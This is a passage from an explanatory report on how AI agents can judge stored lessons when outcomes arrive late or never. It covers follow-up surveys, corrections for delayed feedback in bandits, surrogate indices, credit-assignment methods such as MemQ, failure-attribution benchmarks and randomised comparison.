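|---|---|---|
| Advice trial (Luettgau and colleagues) | Paid research panel, two to three weeks later | About 95% |
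| Maternity care by phone (Jiwani and colleagues) | Prior consent, an appointment, three call attempts and a text message | 91% in Nairobi, 81% in Lusaka |
| New medicine (Desborough and colleagues) | Postal questionnaire a week later, one reminder | 47% |

Many people can drop out over a long gap, even when researchers pay them to take part. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, and offered $10 for a second survey, mostly many months later. Of the original group, 439 people (37%) took part again. The researchers invited only those who had agreed to further contact, so the other 63% includes people who refused in advance as well as people who ignored the invitation.

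The careers agent asks people a year later and doesn't pay them to respond, so it should plan for a response rate nearer to 40% than to 95%. The phone surveys suggest that agreeing a time in advance and trying more than once can help a lot, although the women surveyed had given birth only a week or two earlier.

### Permission and burden

The best time to ask for permission to follow up is during the original conversation, when the client can see what the follow-up is for. The agent should tell the client when it will write, roughly what it will ask and how to stop the messages. It should ask separately for access to records, since a client who is happy to answer five questions may not want software to read their calendar or payslips. Bei and colleagues likewise recommend privacy safeguards, human oversight and user control over what an agent does unprompted.

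An agent can learn more while burdening fewer people with long questionnaires and repeated reminders. Instead of writing once to all 200 clients, it could draw 50 at random and follow up only with them. If 45 answer, the five missing answers leave a range of 10 percentage points, and sampling error adds at most about 12 points at each end. The total range is about 34 points, compared with 60 when the agent wrote to all 200 clients and 80 answered.

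The agent has to stop following up when a client refuses, but it should still count that client among those whose outcome it doesn't know. If 60 of the 200 clients decline any follow-up, including access to records, the range can't fall below 30 points, however often the agent reminds the others.

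## Estimating success while outcomes are still missing

An agent can also lack an outcome because it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the careers agent counts a case as a success when the client moves into a better role, and every client who does so reports it. If a client has reported nothing four weeks after the advice, the employer may have refused or may still be deciding. Such an outcome is censored, meaning the agent hasn't seen it and can't tell whether it will ever arrive.

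The agent can judge its lessons more accurately by working out how many reports it should have received by now. It will underrate them if it counts every silent case as a failure. Leaving silent cases out will make it overrate them, because in this example only successes produce a report.

### Correcting for the age of a case

Let p be the probability that a case eventually succeeds, and let F(a) be the share of eventual successes that are visible by age a. The chance that the agent has already seen a success from a case of age a is p·F(a). Across cases with ages a₁, a₂ and so on, the expected number of visible successes is p·ΣF(aᵢ), so the agent can estimate p by dividing the number of successes it has seen by ΣF(aᵢ).

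Suppose 100 cases, all four weeks old, show 30 successes, and older cases indicate that 60% of eventual successes are visible by then. Dividing 30 by 0.6 gives 50 eventual successes, so the estimated success rate is 50% rather than the 30% seen so far. Of the 70 cases with no success yet, the agent should expect about 20 to succeed later and 50 to fail.

The corrected estimate is less certain than one from 100 finished cases, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points instead of 10. It also depends heavily on F. The same 30 reports would imply a success rate of 75% if only 40% of successes were visible after four weeks, and 37.5% if 80% were visible.

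The correction matters most when the agent compares lessons of different ages. Suppose 20% of eventual successes are visible after one week, 60% after four weeks and 90% after twelve. The agent has used an old lesson and a new one in 100 cases each, and each lesson eventually succeeds in half of its cases.

| | Old lesson | New lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ages of cases | 20 at four weeks, 80 at twelve | 60 at one week, 40 at four |
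| Successes seen so far | 42 | 18 |
| Sum of F(a) | 84 | 36 |
| Uncorrected success rate | 42% | 18% |
| Corrected success rate | 50% | 50% |

The new lesson looks less than half as good only because its cases are more recent. Even if it eventually succeeded 70% of the time, it would have produced only about 25 successes so far. An agent that regularly deletes its lowest-scoring lessons could therefore delete its best one.

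### Delayed purchases in advertising

This way of handling delay comes from online advertising, where a person may see an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Chapelle added a model of the delay to the usual model of whether people buy. The system treats a case as a failure if the person hasn't bought after much longer than the predicted delay, and leaves it out of the training data if it is too early to tell. At the advertising company Criteo, only 35% of purchases came within an hour, and about 13% came from advertisements more than two weeks old.

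*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) uses the estimator above to choose between advertisements while purchases are still arriving. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a result only for the option it picked. The method gives each option an upper confidence bound (UCB), the top of the range in which its true success rate plausibly lies, and picks the option with the highest bound. An option with mostly recent cases has a wide range, so the method keeps trying it instead of dropping it for lack of early successes.

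Vernade and colleagues also considered two simpler methods. One updates an option's average only when feedback arrives, but when only successes produce feedback, every average stays at 100%. The other ignores cases younger than a fixed age. In the long run it learns about as fast as the corrected method, but it did much worse at the beginning in simulations where delays averaged 500 rounds and the learner ignored the latest 1,000. With a twelve-week limit, the careers agent would have 80 usable cases for its old lesson and none for its new one.

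The corrected method requires F, which advertisers can estimate from past sales. The bracket negotiator can't do the same for two-year outcomes until it has contracts that are two years old. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2020) avoids this requirement with a cut-off. Its method counts a case as a failure if it hasn't succeeded by the cut-off, and ignores any later success. This lowers every option's estimated success rate by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A cut-off at twice the average delay captures at least half of the successes. A later cut-off captures more, but the learner has to keep more cases open.

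The factor is the same only if every option has the same delays. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) studies options whose delays differ, so the learner doesn't know how much feedback is missing for each. Lessons could easily differ in this way. Suppose one lesson tells clients to speak to their manager this week, another tells them to wait for their annual review, and each eventually succeeds half the time. After four weeks, 80% of the first lesson's successes might be visible but 40% of the second's. If the agent uses the average of 60% for both, it will estimate their success rates at 67% and 33%. It should estimate a separate F for each lesson whenever it has enough finished cases.

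### When good outcomes arrive sooner than bad ones

Agents often receive reports of both success and failure, and the two may arrive at different speeds. A low bracket price is visible at signing, but late deliveries take months to appear. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to surface.

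Suppose 50 of 100 cases will eventually succeed. After four weeks, the agent has learned of 60% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, so 30 of the 40 reported cases are successes, a rate of 75%. Dividing by F gives the correct rate only if F is measured on successes alone, in which case the estimate is 30/(100 × 0.6) = 50%. If the agent measures F on all outcomes, it gets 40%, and the estimate is 30/(100 × 0.4) = 75%.

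The error can even reverse a ranking, because different lessons can have biases in opposite directions. Suppose the same 60% of fast outcomes and 20% of slow outcomes are visible after 100 cases of each lesson. One lesson succeeds in 40% of cases, with fast successes and slow failures, so its reported success rate is 24/36 = 67%. Another succeeds in 60% of cases, but with slow successes and fast failures, so its reported rate is 12/36 = 33%, half that of the worse lesson.

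Lancewicki and colleagues widen the estimated range of each option's success rate to cover the possible values of the missing results. With 30 successes, 10 failures and 60 missing outcomes, the final success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, before allowing for chance. Their method drops an option only when the top of its range is below the bottom of another option's range.

*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) uses only the top of the range, counting every missing result as a success. The method keeps the lowest score each option has had so far and spreads its choices among the options whose scores are close to the highest. It works even if the best option never reports any results, because reported failures gradually lower the scores of the worse options. Counting missing results as successes is exactly right when every failure is reported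 promptly, as in a delivery log that flags each late shipment.

However, no method can recover information that never arrives. Suppose an agent uses two lessons in 100 cases each, and each lesson has 50 reported successes, 40 reported failures and 10 outcomes that never arrive. If the first lesson's missing cases all succeeded and the second's all failed, the first is better by 10 points. If the reverse happened, the first is worse by 10 points. The agent's records are identical in both situations, so more cases of the same kind won't help it choose. Han proves more generally that when the missing share is as large as the difference between the options, any method must keep losing at a steady rate in at least one of the possible situations.

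### When discarded items never reveal their worth

In bandit problems, the learner still gets a result each time it tries an option, but a memory system can't find out whether an item it discarded would have been useful. Ji and colleagues study a system with a limited store of user facts, which gets feedback only on the facts it keeps, and only after a delay. Researchers call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting", because shoppers find out whether an apple is good only if they buy it.

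One-sided feedback can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose a fact is worth storing if it has at least a 20% chance of being used, and the system initially estimates a 10% chance for facts about a user's travel plans. If the true chance is 30%, a system that always follows its estimate will skip all these facts and never discover the error.

Warm-Start UCB, the method that Ji and colleagues propose, reduces this risk in two ways. It starts from what other users needed, and it gives uncertain facts the benefit of the doubt:

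1. Before the first conversation, it fits a scoring rule to facts from other users, for whom it knows which facts proved useful.
2. For each new fact, it predicts the chance of use and adds a bonus, which is larger for unfamiliar kinds of facts and when many recent results are still pending.
3. It stores the fact if the total is above a threshold.
4. It counts a stored fact as unused until a use appears, and stops watching after a fixed number of rounds.
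5. It updates the scoring rule with these results.

The threshold has to allow for uses that come too late to count. If 60% of eventual uses fall within the waiting period, a fact with a 20% chance of eventual use has only a 12% chance of being used in that period, so the method lowers the threshold from 20% to 12%. An agent can skip this adjustment if it only ranks lessons and the adjustment is the same for all of them, but it needs it if it compares each lesson with a fixed standard.

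Ji and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is its total extra loss compared with a rule that fits the user's habits from the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most the smaller of Tε and (d√T + md)/κ. Here T is the number of facts, ε is the error in the starting rule, d is the number of features that describe a fact, m is the waiting period, and κ is the share of uses that fall within that period. A good starting rule keeps the regret small at first. Over a long history the √T term dominates, so four times as many facts roughly double the regret and halve the average regret per fact. The delay adds a term of md/κ, which doesn't grow with the number of facts. The proof assumes that the user's habits stay the same and that κ is known.

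The researchers tested the method on two sets of synthetic conversation histories for 20 users. The longer set averaged 150 sessions per user. The score is the share of useful retrievals for which the fact was still stored when the system needed it.

| How the system chose what to store | Room for 120 facts | Room for 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored everything, deleting the oldest when full | 20.2% | 73.8% |
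| Asked GPT-5-mini, which saw recent sessions and how full the store was | 18.8% | 63.5% |
| Learned from this user only | 20.8% | 74.4% |
| Learned from other users only | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| Warm-Start UCB, which learned from both | 25.2% | 76.5% |
| Knew in advance which facts would be useful | 54.3% | 100% |

With the small store, almost all of the improvement came from other users' data. Feedback from the current user arrived slowly, since a useful fact was first used about 30 sessions after the system extracted it. At about 16 new facts per session, nearly 500 others would have arrived by then. With the larger store, the user's own feedback contributed more, though the overall gain was still modest. The researchers chose the threshold and bonus size by testing on other users instead of calculating them from the delays, so these results don't directly test the theoretical formula.

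The method's label also measures whether a fact is used, not whether it helps. A fact counts as useful if the system later retrieves it and a language model judges that it would improve the reply. Ji and colleagues checked whether replies drew on such facts, scoring them from 0 to 1. Replies scored 0.48 for drawing on a confirmed fact and 0.12 for an unconfirmed one.

Use may be a reasonable measure of whether a stored fact about a user helped, but not of whether a lesson did. The bracket negotiator could lose money on every contract in which it used its two-year-term lesson, and the lesson would still have a perfect record of use. To judge lessons with Warm-Start UCB, the agent would have to replace the label for use with the client's outcome, which arrives much later and has other causes. The idea of starting from other cases may be easier to apply to lessons, since an agent with records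 from many clients could use them to decide which new lessons are worth trying.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

Instead of waiting for an outcome, an agent can try to predict it from something that it sees sooner. Statisticians call such an early sign a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into one prediction. The bracket negotiator could apply their method as follows:

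1. Collect old contracts for which it knows both the early signs, such as the discount and the first three months of deliveries, and the final value to the client.
2. Fit a model that predicts the final value from the early signs and from what it knew before the negotiation.
3. Apply the model to recent contracts, some negotiated with the lesson and some without it.
4. Subtract the average prediction without the lesson from the average prediction with it.

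Suppose the old contracts show that each extra percentage point of discount raises the final value by 1, while each extra percentage point of late deliveries in the first three months lowers it by 0.5. If the lesson raises the discount by 3 points and late deliveries by 4, its predicted effect is 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = +1. The agent can judge a new lesson within months because the lesson doesn't need to have been used in the old contracts.

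The prediction equals the lesson's true average effect if three conditions hold:

- Unconfoundedness. Among recent contracts that looked alike before the negotiation, whether the agent used the lesson has nothing to do with how the contract would have turned out anyway.
- Surrogacy. Once the agent knows the early signs and the starting situation, knowing whether it used the lesson tells it nothing more about the final value.
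- Comparability. The same early signs and starting situation predict the same final value in the recent contracts as in the old ones.

The agent can meet the first condition by choosing at random when to use the lesson. The other two are harder to secure, and Athey and colleagues show that the two sets of contracts alone aren't enough to test whether the conditions hold. The agent also needs some cases in which it knows the lesson, the early signs and the final outcome.

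### Why a good correlation is not enough

A sign can predict the outcome perfectly in old cases and still mislead the agent about a new lesson. Suppose that without the lesson, 60% of negotiations end in agreement, each agreement is worth 100 to the client, and each failed negotiation is worth nothing. The average value is then 60, and agreement is perfectly correlated with value in these cases.

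The agent then tries the lesson "Give way early on delivery terms." Agreement rises to 75%, but the average deal is now worth only 70. A prediction based on agreement alone would be 0.75 × 100 = 75, a gain of 15. The true average is 0.75 × 70 = 52.5, a loss of 7.5. The agreement rate ranked the agents correctly in TradeWar, but here it makes a harmful lesson look helpful.

Agreement fails the surrogacy condition because a deal made with the lesson is worth less than a deal made without it. At an agreement rate of 75%, the lesson helps only if the average deal is worth more than 80. The agent could correct the prediction by adding the agreed terms to the early signs, if those terms show the loss. If the supplier instead makes up for a low price with worse delivery or quality later, the agent also needs early delivery and quality records.

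Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. But a misleading "clickbait" advertisement may get many more clicks without making anyone want the product. Predicting sales from both clicks and time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake tend to leave quickly.

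A hidden common cause can also produce the correlation. Well-run suppliers may sign quickly and deliver on time, so quick signatures predict good deliveries in old contracts. A lesson that gets a badly run supplier to sign faster won't improve its deliveries. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that a hidden cause can invalidate the prediction even when the lesson affects the outcome only through the early signs. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the early sign but harms the final outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method designed to handle hidden causes.

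### How well early signs have worked

Early signs have predicted long-term effects well in some real trials. Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme that California had evaluated by randomised experiment at four sites. They hid the long-term results at one site, Riverside, and learned the link between early and later results from the other three. Six quarters of data gave estimates close to the programme's actual effect over nine years. The estimated effect on employment also had a 35% smaller standard error than the direct measurement. But early employment is a much better guide to later employment than a signature is to two years of deliveries.

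Online companies have a lot of experience with this problem, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change direction over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used randomised experiments at Netflix. Sigerson and colleagues report that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of the experiments. Two months is still short compared with a bracket contract.

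The experts named some exceptions, including changes to the quality of content, some pricing experiments, and games that charge so aggressively that the players quit. For example, Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. Hard bargaining may be another exception, since it can bring an immediate gain while damaging a relationship.

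The experts also found that elaborate predictions often do no better than an early measurement of the outcome itself. For the bracket negotiator, this suggests using deliveries in the first three months to predict deliveries over two years. The careers agent could ask its usual satisfaction question after three months as well as after a year.

An early sign may stop predicting the final outcome once an agent starts choosing lessons by it. One expert described how a company might find that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it can raise activity on day 7 without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, an agent that negotiates with bracket suppliers and keeps the lessons that improve the first three months of deliveries could end up with lessons that make suppliers rush the early shipments and neglect the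 later ones.

A narrow margin of error doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't include the risk that the conditions are false. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an early sign requires at least some long experiments. The bracket negotiator should therefore follow some contracts for the full two years, with and without the lesson, and replace each prediction with the real result when it arrives. It should include contracts whose early signs looked bad. Online companies usually stop such experiments early, so they learn little about whether the bad signs were right.

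## Passing credit back from an outcome to earlier lessons

When a two-year bracket contract ends, the negotiator finally has a real outcome for the lessons it used. By then it may also have written newer lessons with the old ones in front of it. Suppose three of its lessons form a chain:

- Lesson A: "Offer a two-year term in exchange for a lower unit price."
- Lesson B: "Offer a longer term only with a cap on price rises." The agent wrote this after a case in which it had retrieved A.
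- Lesson C: "Put the cap in the first written offer." The agent wrote this after a case in which it had retrieved B.

If a contract negotiated with lesson C goes well, lessons A and B may deserve some of the credit, because the agent might never have written C without them. The helps-and-hurts ledger would credit only C. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has methods for passing credit further back. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) traces this credit-assignment problem to work by Marvin Minsky in 1961.

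### Temporal differences and eligibility traces

Temporal-difference learning corrects a prediction as soon as a later prediction differs from it. Let V be the predicted value at one stage of a case, V′ the prediction at the next stage, and r any reward in between. The temporal-difference error is δ = r + γV′ − V, where the discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The learner then adds αδ to V, where α is the step size.

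Suppose the negotiator predicts whether a contract will end well at three stages: at signing, after three months and after a year. All three predictions start at 0.5, with γ = 1 and α = 0.2. The first contract ends well, which counts as 1. The predictions at signing and at three months match the ones that follow them, so they don't change. The last error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the one-year prediction to 0.6. After a second good contract, the three-month prediction rises to 0.52 because the one-year prediction is now higher. The prediction at signing doesn't change until the third contract.

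An eligibility trace makes this faster. It records how recently the learner passed through each stage, and it is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is also between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the first contract's error of 0.5 raises the one-year prediction by 0.1, the three-month prediction by 0.05 and the prediction at signing by 0.025.

The agent can also learn before a contract ends. If late deliveries lower the three-month prediction for a contract to 0.2, the agent can immediately lower the prediction it makes at signing. But this correction is only as accurate as the three-month prediction, so it has the same weakness as any other early sign.

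RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a network to predict the final result from the record so far, and credits each step with the change it makes to that prediction. If the predicted chance of success rises from 50% to 80% when the supplier accepts a price cap, that step receives a credit of 0.3.

Hindsight credit assignment divides an action's frequency among successful cases by its overall frequency. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the success rate with the action divided by the overall success rate. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses this relationship so that it only has to estimate one success probability for each situation.

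The ratio can still credit a useless lesson. In the earlier furniture-sales example, the agent used the lesson "Mention early that other buyers are interested" in 100 of 200 cases (50%) and in 64 of the 110 successes (58%). The ratio is 1.16, so the lesson gets credit although it never changed a buyer's decision. In strong markets alone, the agent used it in 80% of cases and 80% of successes (56 of 70), so the ratio is 1 and the lesson gets no credit. Hindsight credit is right here only if the agent's description of the situation includes the state of the market.

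### How MemQ credits older lessons

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies eligibility traces to an agent's memory store. Each memory has a value, Q. When the agent writes a new memory after a task, the system records the memories the agent had retrieved for that task as the new memory's parents. These links form a provenance graph showing which memories contributed to which.

For each task, MemQ does the following:

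1. It finds memories similar enough to the task and ranks them by a weighted sum of similarity and value.
2. The agent attempts the task with the top few memories and receives a result R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The system writes a new memory, whose starting value is the average of its parents' values.
4. For each memory it retrieved, the system calculates δ = R + γQ(new) − Q(retrieved).
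5. It passes this error back through the graph. An ancestor d links behind the retrieved memory receives α(γλ)ᵈδ.

The credit weakens with each link rather than with time. This suits slow outcomes because a parent lesson the agent wrote two years ago receives as much credit as one it wrote yesterday.

Suppose the negotiator retrieves only lesson C, the contract succeeds, and the agent writes a new lesson, D. Lessons A, B and C all have a value of 0.5, so D starts at 0.5 too. Two of the paper's benchmarks use α = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8. With these settings, δ = 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.75, and γλ = 0.4.

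| Lesson | Links behind C | Weight | Change in value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 | 0.725 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.090 | 0.590 |
| A | 2 | 0.16 | 0.3 × 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.036 | 0.536 |

If the contract had failed, δ would have been −0.25, and C would have lost only 0.075. Success changes the value more than failure does because Q includes the expected value of the lessons that C helps to produce, as well as the success rate.

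Positive credit from a descendant can reduce a memory's gain, because the system adds up the memory's changes over a round of tasks and divides the total by the number of paths that delivered them. Suppose the agent had also retrieved A by itself for another successful case in the same round. That case alone would have raised A by 0.225. With the 0.036 from its descendant C included, A rises by only (0.225 + 0.036)/2 = 0.13.

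Liao and colleagues prove that if the set of cases and the graph stay the same, and the system doesn't cap each change, repeated updates settle on a single set of values. Each lesson's value is then the average result of the cases in which the agent retrieved it, plus γ times the average value of the lessons the agent wrote after those cases. These final values don't depend on λ, so passing credit further back can help the updates reach them sooner but doesn't change them. The proof doesn't cover a store that keeps growing, as a working agent's does.

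The proof also shows that confounders distort MemQ's values, as they do the ledger's scores. The useless lesson about other buyers had a success rate of 64%, and an equally useless lesson that the agent used mostly in weak markets would have a rate of 46%. If each lesson has a long line of descendants that the agent uses in the same mix of markets, their values with γ = 0.5 approach 0.64/(1 − 0.5) = 1.28 and 0.46/(1 − 0.5) = 0.92, which doubles the false gap between them from 0.18 to 0.36.

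Like the ledger, MemQ credits memories that the agent retrieved but ignored, and it gives every memory retrieved for a task the full result.

MemQ nevertheless improved results on tasks that are scored quickly. Liao and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks of coding, data analysis and other work with software tools. An agent with MemQ succeeded on an average of 56.2% of tasks it hadn't practised, compared with 48.5% for an agent without memory. MemP, the best rival, reached 53.7%, and MemRL, which updates only the memories it has just retrieved, reached 53.2%. On each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, MemQ led the best rival by less than one point.

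The researchers also stopped the observed errors from reaching older memories, which lowered success on unpractised tasks by 8.6, 4.4 and 4.9 points on three benchmarks. The largest drop was three problems out of 35, so the size of the benefit from passing errors back is uncertain.

The agent succeeded more often when its top-ranked memory had a high value. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, it succeeded in 17% of runs when that memory's value was in the lowest range, and in 92% when the value was between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Useful memories would produce this pattern, but easy tasks could too. The agent practised the same tasks ten times, so it may have given high values to memories from easy tasks and then retrieved them for those tasks again.

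### Comparing one memory with another

MemQ spreads credit for a result over the memories the agent retrieved, without checking what would have happened with different ones. Two other systems make that comparison directly, but they use it to train the model's weights rather than to score stored lessons.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, study agents that keep a running summary during a long search for information. A wrong final answer may be the summary's fault, but it may also come from a faulty search result or poor reasoning. After each update to the summary, HiMPO uses the model to calculate how probable the known correct answer is with the new summary and with the old one. The question and the latest search result stay the same. The update's basic credit is

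Δ = S(new summary) − S(old summary),

where S is the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. If the new summary leaves out an important date that the old one contained, the correct answer becomes less probable and Δ is negative. If a search returns a wrong date and the summary copies it faithfully, Δ stays near zero, because the model can see the wrong search result either way. HiMPO therefore avoids blaming the summary for the search tool's mistake.

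HiMPO then adjusts this credit using hindsight. It gives a helpful update more weight if the model, after seeing the correct answer, would have been more likely to write that update than the ones from parallel attempts. On Local Wiki Search, a question-answering benchmark, HiMPO beat an earlier method, MemPO, by 2.6 points on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and by 2.2 points on exact matches.

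The bracket negotiator has no correct answer to put into this formula. It could calculate whether a lesson makes a particular message more likely, but that wouldn't show whether the message is good for the client.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different unfair comparison. It trains a model to build a memory over as many as 32 conversation sessions. A common training method, GRPO, runs several attempts and rewards those that beat the group's average. But an attempt that saved poor notes in session 3 starts session 20 at a disadvantage, so its score doesn't reliably show how well it handled session 20. Memory-R2 therefore picks some sessions at random, restores the memory from just before each one, and runs that session several times. These runs start from the same notes, so earlier mistakes can't explain the differences between them.

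Memory-R2 scored 49.7 on F1, with 6.7% of the required evidence missing from memory, compared with 46.6 and 10.2% under ordinary GRPO. Gradually lengthening the training conversations mattered far more, since F1 fell to 24.1 without it. The scores for the repeated sessions come from questions with known answers, which the system asks as soon as the session ends. The careers agent could restore its own notes in the same way, but it couldn't return its client to the situation they were in last March.

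Some decisions also never receive the credit they earned. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses when to retrieve, merge or delete memories. After each task, it credits every choice it made during that task, giving the most credit to the latest ones. The researchers acknowledge that merging or deleting memories may help in later tasks without receiving credit. Suppose the negotiator merges six overlapping lessons about delivery dates during a case that then fails for other reasons. The controller would count the merge as a mistake, even if it improved the next twenty cases.

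### Asking a model what went wrong

The easiest way to assign credit is to give a model the transcript and the outcome and ask it to explain what happened. *MASkills* (2026) describes a system in which a model reviews each written skill the agents used and states whether it helped, was redundant or caused a failure, compared with what would have happened without it. The model also comments on effects that no single skill explains, which may suggest a new skill. But the system doesn't run the task again without the skill, so the comparison is the model's guess.

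Researchers have tested the related ability to find the step that caused a failed run, usually defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark. The paper's best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time but found the exact step only 14.2% of the time. By June 2026, *FALAT* had reported finding the exact step in 46.0% of the benchmark's automatically generated transcripts and 29.1% of its longer, hand-made ones.

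Leading models can now do about as well when simply asked. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models, both with a single prompt and with a more elaborate procedure. In that procedure, the model first links each step to the earlier steps whose results or instructions it used. It then looks for suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and which later steps relied on it. In one case, an agent retrieved a correct table of films at step 12, overlooked a film in it at step 16, and gave a wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

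| Benchmark | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short transcripts | Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long transcripts | Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all transcripts | Single prompt (Deng and colleagues) | 15–18% |
| Who&When, all transcripts | DeFA | 49–53% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text transcripts | Single prompt (Deng and colleagues) | 68–72% |
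| Who&When Pro, 300 text transcripts | DeFA | 76–80% |

The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for long transcripts imply a test set of 28 transcripts, so the best and worst of those five models differ by four transcripts. Models may also contain more relevant information than appears in their answers. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a small Qwen model, the classifiers found the faulty step in 47.6% of short transcripts, whereas the model's own answers were correct in at most 14.3%.

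Scores are higher on Who&When Pro partly because of how its designers made the failures. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This shows that the inserted error caused the failure, but the insertion can also leave clues to where the error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two agent systems in the benchmark that record the agent's reasoning. A simple classifier found 95–100% of the inserted errors by reading each step's reasoning separately from the rest of the run.

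Xu and Gao found that models trained on such examples relied on these clues. General-purpose models didn't seem to rely on them, but the three they tested on one of the systems found only 56–59% of the errors. The AFTraj benchmark also includes mistakes agents made on their own, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 30 of those 55 mistakes. Newer models may do better, but these tests all assume that one identifiable step caused the failure. A bracket contract can go badly because the price of steel fell, even if the transcript contains no wrong step.

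Even an imperfect diagnosis can help an agent write better lessons. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns records of past runs into written skills. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own procedure. The careers agent could therefore use a model's explanation to write a pending lesson but shouldn't count that explanation as evidence for the lesson.

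### Why sharing out credit doesn't establish a cause

A factor can be present in most failures without causing them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from ActBench, a collection of attacks on AI agents. Of the successful attacks the researchers could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through replies from online services rather than through local files. This figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, because 84.6% of all the classified tasks used that route. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the researchers couldn't tell which route was more dangerous.

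They conclude that reading a finished transcript can't reveal whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. To show that part of an agent's history caused its failure, they want researchers to restore the agent to an earlier point, change only that part, and let it continue.

Many credit methods also need far more practice than a negotiator gets. MemQ's agents made between 3,500 and 8,000 practice runs on each of the five benchmarks of coding and tool use. At one contract every two weeks, the bracket negotiator would need about 135 years to complete 3,500 contracts.

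The method in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) works with only 10 to 70 attempts, but the agent makes them all at the same game or simulated task, which restarts each time. The method gives less credit for reaching a score that the agent has already reached several times. The negotiator could likewise give a lesson little credit for a price that the supplier usually accepts.

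More practice may not be enough if the agent always chooses when to use a lesson in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that a record of the text, the action and the result can leave it unclear even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the negotiator signs 100 contracts, half with a lesson and half without it, and all of them succeed. It used the lesson whenever the supplier was short of orders, but its records don't mention this. Two explanations fit those records equally well:

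- The lesson was essential with the suppliers that were short of orders and would have done no harm with the others. Using it everywhere would give 100 successes, and never using it would give 50.
- The lesson made no difference with the suppliers that were short of orders and would have ruined the deals with the others. Using it everywhere would give 50 successes, and never using it would give 100.

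Another thousand contracts of the same kind would fit both explanations. To find out which is right, the negotiator has to leave the lesson out in some cases where it would normally use it, or use it in some where it normally wouldn't. MemQ does something similar on some benchmarks, where it picks memories at random up to 10% of the time. But it combines the results of those tasks with all the others, so its values don't benefit from the comparison the random choices make possible.

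## Varying at random which lessons are used

An agent can make a fair comparison by tossing a coin before each case to decide whether to use a lesson, then recording the results with and without it separately. Suppose the furniture seller does this with "Mention early that other buyers are interested", the lesson that never changes a buyer's decision. Sales still succeed 70% of the time in a strong market and 40% in a weak one. Out of 100 cases in each market, about 50 get the lesson. The agent succeeds in about 35 + 20 = 55 of the 100 cases with the lesson, and in about 55 of the 100 without it. Choosing at random removes the false gap of 18 points, even though the agent never recorded the state of the market.

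The coin flip works equally well against confounders nobody has thought of, because nothing about the case can affect how the coin lands. When there are only a few cases, chance may still put more strong markets on one side, but the margin of error accounts for this imbalance, which shrinks as cases accumulate.

Flipping a coin to decide whether to use the lesson on each contract would also have explained why all 100 contracts succeeded, because failures would have appeared either among the contracts with the lesson or among those without it.

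### When the odds are uneven

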